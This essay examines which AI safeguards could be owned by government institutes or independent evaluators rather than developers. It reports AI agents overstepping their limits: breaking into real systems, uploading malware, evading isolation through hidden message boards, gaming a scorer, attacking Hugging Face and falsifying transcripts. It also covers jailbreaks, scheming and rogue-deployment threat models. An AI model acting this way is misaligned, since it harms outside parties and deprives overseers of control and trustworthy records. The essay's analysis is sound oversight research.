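# Which AI safeguards could be owned by parties independent of the developer

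## The case for leaving safeguards with the developer

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, usually design, run and judge their own safeguard layers, which are barriers between an AI system and harm, such as pre-release tests and filters for dangerous requests. Defenders of this approach, including a White House that prefers industry to police itself, point out that the developer has the expertise and computing power and can observe the model continuously. Many layers are also built into the training process or the system that answers users' requests, where an outsider cannot act quickly. One owner is easier to hold responsible than several. Every outsider with deep access to a model also adds to the risk that someone will steal or leak it.

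### Expertise and sight of the model

The people who trained a model know what went into it, how earlier versions misbehaved and which prompts and tools get the most out of it. This knowledge matters for testing because a model will look safer than it is if testers fail to draw out a dangerous ability. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford memo, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) accept that much of the expertise and data behind evaluations (tests of a model's abilities or of its safeguards) lies in the private sector. They consider AI companies a cost-effective option for developing evaluations that need a lot of expertise and close access to the model.

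A developer with continuous access to its own systems can find and respond to problems quickly. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on July 23 to search the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems. It later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. An outside evaluator would have had neither the records nor the authority to do this.

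However, the company had the records for months before it reviewed them. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI disclosed, on July 21, that its own models had escaped a test environment. The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. This is only modest evidence for outside review, since preparing the material led staff to the incident but METR did not find it itself.

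The fullest statement of the developers' position is the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum is an industry body of frontier developers, and its report describes what member firms do or have considered doing. In its view outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal ones, and developers should bring them in "in appropriate contexts". The internal process has two stages:

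- In the capability assessment, the developer's own team tests whether a model crosses a danger threshold, for example whether it could give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. A model that crosses the threshold goes on to the next stage.
- In the mitigation assessment, the developer applies safeguards, tests how well they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

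Outsiders can take part in both stages, and the Frontier Model Forum gives them three functions. They can confirm the developer's work by re-running tests, reviewing the methods or checking the reasoning that leads from results to a safety claim. For example, an assessor might check whether a set of laboratory questions measures the step that experts think holds weapon-makers back. Outsiders can also test whether a conclusion holds by using their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. Or they can add knowledge or capacity that the internal team lacks.

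Much of this is persuasive as an argument about who should do the testing. But under the Forum's scheme the developer also sets the threshold, decides whether to invite an outsider, chooses the timing and depth of the visit, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The report even allows "internal assessors who are sufficiently independent" of the testing team to carry out the open-ended assessments that are meant to supply a fresh view. Commercial pressure inside one company could then distort the threshold, the test and the verdict. This is a common-cause failure, in which one shared condition disables several layers at once.

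Expertise does little to protect against it. The Forum's own list of flaws that reviewers find in safety arguments includes treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, dismissing contrary findings, and being overconfident about the limits of attackers. A skilled team can make all of these mistakes about its own product. The Forum also concedes that developers may lack the data or expertise to test in highly specialised or classified areas, which include some of the gravest weapons risks. Its point that few outside organisations can yet do rigorous and secure assessments is stronger. The shortage limits what anyone can hand over to outside assessors for now, but it is also a reason to develop more of them.

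### Speed and undivided responsibility

Some safeguards exist only as part of the product. Developers change the model itself by training it to refuse certain requests, and they run classifiers (models that label prompts and outputs as allowed or dangerous) on live traffic. When a new way around these defences spreads, whoever runs the serving system can change a filter or block an account at once. An outside owner would need access to that system, and engineers to work on it, before it could do the same. Where harm could come soon and no adequate evaluation exists, Thurnherr and colleagues want the quickest actor to develop one, and that will often be the developer.

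Speed is a good reason for the developer to operate the safeguards. The standard for a filter changes more slowly, and a body outside the company could set it before release by deciding which requests count as dangerous and how many of them the filter may let through. An outsider who can only send prompts and read the answers could then measure a fair part of the filter's performance. In an emergency, the developer would act first and the outside body would judge the action afterwards.

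The same Anthropic incidents support the argument from undivided responsibility. They all happened in evaluations built by one outside partner, which Anthropic names as Irregular. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. It did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, and neither company noticed. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Checking every internet path before the tests and watching the logs as they ran would each have helped, but the two companies shared this work and did neither task well enough.

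A defender of in-house safeguards can fairly say that splitting ownership causes this kind of confusion. But Anthropic and Irregular had split a single operating task, the sealing of a test environment. Their experience does not show that confusion would arise if one party ran a layer and another judged the results. For the operating task itself, Anthropic has drawn a sensible lesson and says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

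Knowing exactly who is responsible for a safeguard helps little if nobody outside the company can tell whether it worked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate, and that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

### The security cost of outside access

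Security is probably the hardest objection to answer, because leaks through outsiders have happened. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recounts that Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved external researchers in February 2023, and that the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run a copy.

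A more recent case involves Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat got into the model the day it was publicly announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier taken from the training startup Mercor, and guessed where the model was. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access. The contractor was a vendor, not an evaluator, but giving more people access raises the chance of a leak in either case.

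Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, tried to identify the dangers of each type of access. They consulted 39 experts, including engineers from frontier developers, evaluators, red teamers (testers who attack a system as an adversary would) and cybersecurity specialists. Three online workshops between October and December 2025 covered, in turn, how to think about the risk, how to map it by type of access, and how to reduce it. Participants and other specialists then reviewed drafts in January and February 2026.

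The result is a matrix with types of access as rows and risks as columns. The risks are theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypass of its safety controls, accidental exposure, compromised credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. A further column covers weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm. A rating of "high" means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and the attack would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means the access meaningfully helps, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited.

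| Access given to the evaluator | Risks that Hurel and colleagues rate high |
|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Safety bypass |
| Reading weights, activations and architecture | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Changing weights or safety controls | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, persistent access |
| System prompts and settings | None |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
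| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and outside systems | Persistent access |
| Servers and computing infrastructure | Compromised credentials, persistent access |

Hurel and colleagues rank the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous type of access, because an intruder could plant a backdoor or remove the safety training, and every later user would get the altered model. They rank prompting and access to evaluation data as the least dangerous, but every type carries some risk. Someone who can only send prompts may still collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, a method known as distillation.

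The proposal includes technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. To guard against theft, evaluators would work with the weights inside secure enclaves that allow no export, the parties would log and review sessions, and contracts would require the destruction of data afterwards. To guard against safety bypass, fine-tuning (further training of the model) would take place in an isolated environment, red teams would work within limited time windows, and the parties would agree on rules for disclosing findings. Credentials would expire automatically, and evaluators would pass a security check before receiving them. The developer is responsible for every technical control, and most of the remaining controls are joint. This is reasonable for security, but it leaves the developer in control of its own evaluators' access.

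The matrix is limited evidence. Its ratings are expert judgements that the paper calls "merely indicative", some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the examples do not come from third-party evaluation. Google supported the project. The paper also leaves out government regulators, so the ratings do not cover public bodies with their own security clearances.

Even if the matrix is accurate, it is a poor argument for shutting outsiders out, and Hurel and colleagues reject a blanket restriction. Much useful outside work needs only the less dangerous kinds of access. A red team can attack a released filter through prompts, and an auditor can review a company's procedures from documents and interviews. Tests that depend on fine-tuning a model or inspecting its internals are more difficult, because they carry real security risks and need good controls.

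An independent party's security also has to be compared with the developer's actual security. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing infrastructure. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the public first learned of Mythos because a lapse left details of the model in a publicly accessible database.

Other industries have tended to deal with secrecy by involving the state. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, eight of them American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, accounting and medical software. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the information was sensitive, the possible harm to third parties was high, the risks were uncertain and claims were costly to verify. The study covers only nine cases and does not measure whether the regimes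 work. Still, its findings suggest that secrecy should influence the choice of outside auditor but is little reason to do without one.

### Which evaluations to leave in-house

Thurnherr and colleagues offer a way to decide this evaluation by evaluation. They deal with who should develop a test, and note that the line between developing, running and interpreting one is often blurred. Their criteria come under eight headings, the first four about the risk and the rest about the method:

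- how rare the necessary knowledge of the risk is, for instance in virology
- whether the work needs classified information
- how urgent the evaluation is
- how well the incentives of whoever develops it fit with preventing the harm
- how much access to the model the method requires
- what the evaluation costs to develop
- how rare the necessary technical skill is
- how easily a public body could verify that the evaluation works

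The first step is to identify the actors who have the skills, clearances, access and money to do the work. The second is to choose the most suitable of them, based on who would be fastest and who is independent enough for a risk of that size. If a capable actor's interests diverge from the public's, the decision depends on whether, and how soon, a public body would notice a defective evaluation.

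A company does well on the first step and badly on the second, and the worked examples reflect this. Thurnherr and colleagues assign government institutes the tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, which need both classified information and near-complete access. They would have public bodies fund several third parties to test whether a model helps novices with unclassified biology, and to run cyber-misuse tests that need only prompts. Governments might also require companies to develop some evaluations of their own on these two subjects, provided that others can verify them. None of the examples leaves an evaluation to the company alone. The scheme would keep in-house the work that outsiders can check and urgent work that the company can do fastest.

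Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing it, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence. They expect that developers could help collect evidence in every type of AI audit, the task where expertise and access to the model matter most. For the most critical tests, which examine a model's internals, they want public bodies directly involved, possibly in a joint team with senior company staff. A similar arrangement already exists in American nuclear cybersecurity, where operators help public bodies develop audits and collect evidence, but only the public bodies judge it. A frontier developer's expertise and security concerns would justify giving it the operator's role in such a scheme, but not letting it set the standard or judge the result.

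## Government testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already do part of the judging that a developer should not do for itself. Taxpayers fund both, so neither loses a client over a harsh finding, and neither sells a model. Their staff can also work with classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, which is why Thurnherr and colleagues would give such institutes the tests for advanced bioweapons. Britain's response to AI risks also draws on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the state's cyber-defence agency, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

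A legislature can give a public tester legal powers, as legislatures have in other industries. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws a comparison with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars with dummies inside, analyses and publishes the data, and sets national safety standards. An agency with these powers comes close to full outside ownership of a safeguard, in which someone other than the developer sets the standard, runs the test, pays for it and decides what follows from the result.

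Even without such powers, a government can act on what its testers find. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found it substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before. Ministers then wrote to British business leaders about the danger, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). A private evaluator could have published the same finding, but few companies would have received a government letter about it.

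### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI is a directorate of a government department, with no statute of its own. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced the institute that November. The developers' early involvement probably helped AISI get access early on without a law requiring it.

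AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI. ABC News reports that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with recruiting top technical people into government for lower salaries than the private sector pays.

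Developers give AISI their models voluntarily, often before release. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both Anthropic's Mythos and its generally available counterpart, Fable (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI has also shared unreleased models, and Google DeepMind has a research agreement with the institute. AISI also tests models after release, and it needs no permission to test those with downloadable weights.

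### CAISI and the August 2026 framework

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It too works through voluntary agreements. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) lists five developers that have signed them: Anthropic and OpenAI, followed in May 2026 by Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

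The institute's leadership has been unstable this year. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, says that in the spring the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials, science policy head Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage CAISI. In October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior staff to the White House to work under them.

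On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government certain advanced models before release, mainly for cybersecurity. Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies would learn the details.

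Some of the framework's contents are known. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a testing window of up to 30 days before public release and a classified threshold for which models qualify. *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that the framework excludes open models and that the White House was still deciding in August what NIST and the federal cybersecurity agency would do.

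Officials have a fair reason to keep the threshold and test questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to pass and an attacker could learn what the government fears. Security seems a weaker reason to hide who runs the review or what happens when a model does badly. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether the framework works as a safeguard or only keeps officials informed.

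### From agreement to repair

The best-documented government test is the one that CAISI, the American institute, ran on ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a browser and a computer for its user. OpenAI described the test in September 2025 in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. CAISI ran it under an August 2024 agreement that gave the institute access to major OpenAI models before and after release.

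In July 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI's staff early access to its agent so that they could learn how the system was built. They then attacked the released product to see how an outsider could take control of the agent, and found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed. The flaws seemed useless at first because other protections prevented an attacker from exploiting them. The team then combined them with an attack on the model itself, and this worked about half the time. The full attack would have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

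CAISI reported this privately to OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day. The public heard about them some weeks later.

The case is good evidence for outside testing. Each protection looked adequate by itself, and it took people with experience of both ordinary software security and AI agents to see how the protections failed together. But the developer chose to publicise this success, and the flaw was easy to fix, so the case provides little evidence of what would happen if a finding threatened a launch date.

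AISI had deeper access in its part of the same programme, where it tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards and model versions without the usual refusals. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, and switch off individual protections to see what the others caught. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers.

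The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing. AISI's red team looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, and found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the effort required rose steeply. Experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

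That is a large improvement, and the developers deserve much of the credit. But specialists still needed no more than a working day to defeat a filter that its owner had judged fit for release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count dozens of vulnerabilities that AISI has found in tests before release. Neither institute publishes a running account of how many such vulnerabilities developers left open at launch, which is what an outsider would most like to know.

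Government testers also make operating mistakes. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and, with help from the NCSC, tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It could resume most of the work by October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The failure resembles the one that Anthropic shared with Irregular. Public ownership did not prevent it, though AISI did stop its own work and explain why, which somewhat harmed its reputation.

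### Testing by permission

A tester that depends on developers' goodwill can lose access suddenly, as AISI did in September 2026. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and AJ Bell reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, faced questions about it in the Commons. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House asked both companies later that month to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

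Access returned after 17 days, when the administration reversed its request. A frontier developer can test and release a model in less time than that. The gap also showed that AISI can lose access regardless of what the developers want, because the companies it depends on answer to another government. CAISI does not have this problem, although its agreements are just as voluntary.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises AISI's work and points out that it "is not a regulator". Under a voluntary system, developers remain free to withhold unreleased models from the institute, keep incidents to themselves, and proceed when they disagree with the institute about a model's safety. The report also lists weak controls on companies' internal use of models before release, for which a pre-release test may come too late.

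Ministers answer that the voluntary system gets results and that compulsion could backfire. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for mandatory independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, and that Britain might lose access to the technology if it legislated alone. The risk is real for a mid-sized market. But dependence on foreign developers also makes voluntary access fragile, as the events of September had just shown, so his argument supports acting jointly with other countries more than it supports leaving things as they are.

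### Political direction

A testing institute's independence from developers is less useful if politicians can distort its results. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. ABC News, citing two former officials, reports that the institute's staff now answer informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Hatheway had earlier objected to the institute's design because CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, an odd role for an examiner.

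Supporters of the new arrangement say that closeness to the president could bring the institute more prominence and more money. The argument about money has merit, since a body with $10 million a year cannot test every important model thoroughly, and OpenAI itself has asked policymakers to give CAISI more support. A White House official also told The Information that there had been coordination problems. But a more prominent institute would still need to publish its results. If it reports only to its political superiors, the public cannot tell whether its tests found no problems or the findings were withheld.

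AISI is better placed, but it also answers to ministers. In September 2026 the Commons committee complained to AISI's director that a July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The delay may just be slow administration, but Parliament is the body that would have to notice if a minister pressured the testers.

Political pressure can cause a common-cause failure, in which the developer and the testing institute fail together. A government that wants its companies to beat China has a reason to hurry both. The developer would then shorten its safety work at the same time as the institute judged the results more leniently, so the institute's testing would add much less protection than it seems to.

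### The government as customer

The US government also buys from the companies it tests. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work. That is about twenty times what CAISI receives in a year.

A government eager to use a model may not want to hear that it needs another two months of work. Its disputes with developers can also undermine trust in its safety findings. AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026) recounts that Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that in March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk to national security. Whatever the merits of that dispute, if an American agency now calls a model dangerous,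 the developer can plausibly claim that the finding is about something else.

No public evidence indicates that the spending or the quarrel has changed a CAISI test result. The buyers work in the Defense Department and the testers in the Commerce Department, which used to be a reasonable defence against such influence. That defence weakens as the testers move under the White House, which directs both departments.

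The British government is tied to AI developers more through partnerships than through purchases. It is putting £100 million into a new national AI biosecurity laboratory, and EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in resources between them. The laboratory is separate from AISI, but relying on this contribution gives ministers another reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models AISI tests.

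Being a customer can also help, because a government that runs a model on its own networks is harmed when the safeguards fail and so has a direct interest in finding the faults. It can also write inspection into the contract. The same American proposal cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff inside weapons contractors' plants to oversee production, and calls for independent examiners inside AI developers too. Neither CAISI's agreements nor the August framework, as far as officials have described it, uses the government's purchasing power in this way.

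### The test and the decision

Independent ownership of a safeguard involves setting its standard, running it, paying for it and deciding what happens as a result. Government testing institutes hold two of these four roles fairly securely.

| Part of the layer | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for an acceptable result | Mostly the developer | Mostly the developer, though a classified threshold selects the models for review |
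| Running the test | AISI, on models the developer supplies | CAISI, with other agencies' roles unsettled in August 2026 |
| Paying for it | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| Deciding what follows | The developer | The developer, under informal pressure from the White House |

The lack of a standard gets less attention than the lack of power to block a release, but it may be easier to fix. The Commons committee puts undefined harms and risk thresholds first among the ten gaps it identifies. Without a threshold, AISI can tell a developer that its filter took seven hours to break, and the developer can reply that seven hours is enough. A government could publish a minimum standard without any new power over companies, and people could then at least see when a launch fell short of it.

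The committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to make the decision using AISI's evidence. This division is sensible because how much risk a country should accept is a political question, and testers have no special authority to settle it. In the United States, politicians have already taken some of that power without a statute. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The president's staff hold that power, and no published rule ties their decisions to CAISI's findings.

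## Independent evaluators and red teams

Private organisations also test frontier models and check developers' safety claims. Unlike the government institutes, they don't report to a minister. METR, a nonprofit, studies what AI agents can do and whether they might act against their developers' wishes. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Transluce, another nonprofit, evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. SecureBio works on biological risks. None of these groups has legal power over a developer, and they get access to unreleased models only when a developer agrees.

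They do three kinds of work:

- **Testing a model.** The evaluator sets the model tasks of its own, or attacks it as a red team. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) recalls that in 2024 the group showed frontier models scheming in controlled settings, and that in 2025 it worked with OpenAI to find out how well the company's training reduced this.
- **Reviewing a risk report.** The developer writes an argument that a model's risks are acceptable. The evaluator reads it along with non-public evidence and publishes an opinion.
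- **Working inside the company.** Embedded evaluators have access to internal systems and talk to the staff who train and monitor the models.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR published its review in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support this argument.

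Much of the criticism concerned a survey about how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR considered the results weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, which might bring some of the same danger sooner.

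METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests indicated that the model could not do the research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. METR then issued an updated review based on the revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

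An earlier METR review assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak. Its main disagreement was about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. METR thought this might have made Anthropic's alignment tests less sensitive, and it pointed to minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Anthropic sent METR a revised report on March 3, about three weeks after the original.

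These reviews are good evidence that an outsider can find faults in a developer's reasoning and say so publicly, but much weaker evidence that an outsider can help decide whether to release a model. In both cases, METR was reassured partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 without a disaster, and that evidence isn't available before a launch.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16. It assesses the companies' internal use of AI agents rather than the safety of one model before its release.

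Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It also shared non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. No company had a right to approve the public report, and METR describes this as an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

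The main danger under study was a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR organised the evidence as a detective might:

- means: what harmful actions the agents could carry out
- motive: whether they might attempt them
- opportunity: whether the attempts could succeed against the company's safeguards

It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

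METR openly describes how it accommodated the companies. Any company could leave the study silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships. These accommodations would tend to make the report milder, so its warning about rogue deployments deserves to be taken seriously, but the absence of criticism of a particular company is only weak evidence in that company's favor.

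### The argument for embedding

Until recently, outside evaluators often got a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on September 29, argues that this is too late and too shallow, for three reasons:

1. Some of the worst risks can arise during training and internal use. Developers put new models to work inside the company long before the public sees them, and Apollo Research has noted elsewhere that such models may be able to modify code and run commands without robust oversight. A misaligned model could start a rogue deployment there, or tamper with the training of its successor.
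2. The risk depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. The same model is more dangerous in a company whose monitors miss some of its uses, or whose staff do not follow up on warnings. Testers can't discover either problem by sending prompts.
3. A model may notice that it is in a test. If it is also capable of deception, it could behave well for the evaluators and differently afterwards, as Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May.

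Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees, starting well before a model is finished. Evaluators would use this access to check four claims that Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make with confidence: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests and red teaming did not bring out such behaviour, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that someone would have noticed if the model had reasoned about doing so.

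Embedding evaluators inside the company only partly addresses evaluation awareness. They can read records of ordinary work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. But they still have to recognise subversion in those records, and a model that hides its reasoning would make this harder.

### The Hugging Face incident

Apollo's main example began in May 2026, when OpenAI was training research models that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had meant to keep many of the agents in these runs apart from each other and off the internet. But the agents left each other messages in an internal system for distributing software packages, and used the same system to reach the internet.

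An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. But when heavy agent activity brought the system down on July 4, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board. Staff closed some security holes and rebuilt the system, and the company resumed testing the models' hacking skills.

By July 8 the agents had a new message board. Many had received impossible tasks and began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed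 the intrusion.

This incident is strong evidence for Apollo's claims about internal use and company procedures. The model that drove the attack was never going to be released, so no pre-release test would have covered it. The failure was also partly due to how information moved between OpenAI's teams. The incident is weaker evidence that models behave better when they notice a test, since these agents knew a scorer would judge them and misbehaved anyway.

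It is less clear that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own employees had all the access that Apollo asks for, and some of them saw the warning signs about six weeks beforehand. An outsider might have missed the signs too, or reported them to the wrong people. Embedding would have helped most if the evaluator's job had been to look specifically for this behaviour and report it directly to senior management or the board.

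Afterwards, OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee working under contract to METR. The three spent six days on its premises over three visits. OpenAI arranged the last visit because the investigators had said their data were incomplete, and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

Their report does more than confirm OpenAI's account. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, while METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. This matters to outside investigators because transcripts are their main evidence of what a model did. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that METR's report quotes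 the models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI's technical report contains almost none of it. OpenAI's accompanying blog post does quote some.

The investigation did not cover the earlier misbehaviour in training, OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned repairs. These bear most directly on Apollo's argument, and the public has to rely on OpenAI for information about them.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions and AEF-1

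In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers called for embedded evaluators. On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, responded with an open letter on what embedding should involve. More than 100 people signed it, among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

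1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
2. **Several viewpoints.** Each developer embeds more than one organisation, covers a range of risks, and lets the evaluators explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
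3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The developer may redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** A developer cannot punish an unwelcome finding with a lawsuit, and the evaluator's funding survives the dispute.
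5. **Access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one to one. Customers' sensitive data are an exception.

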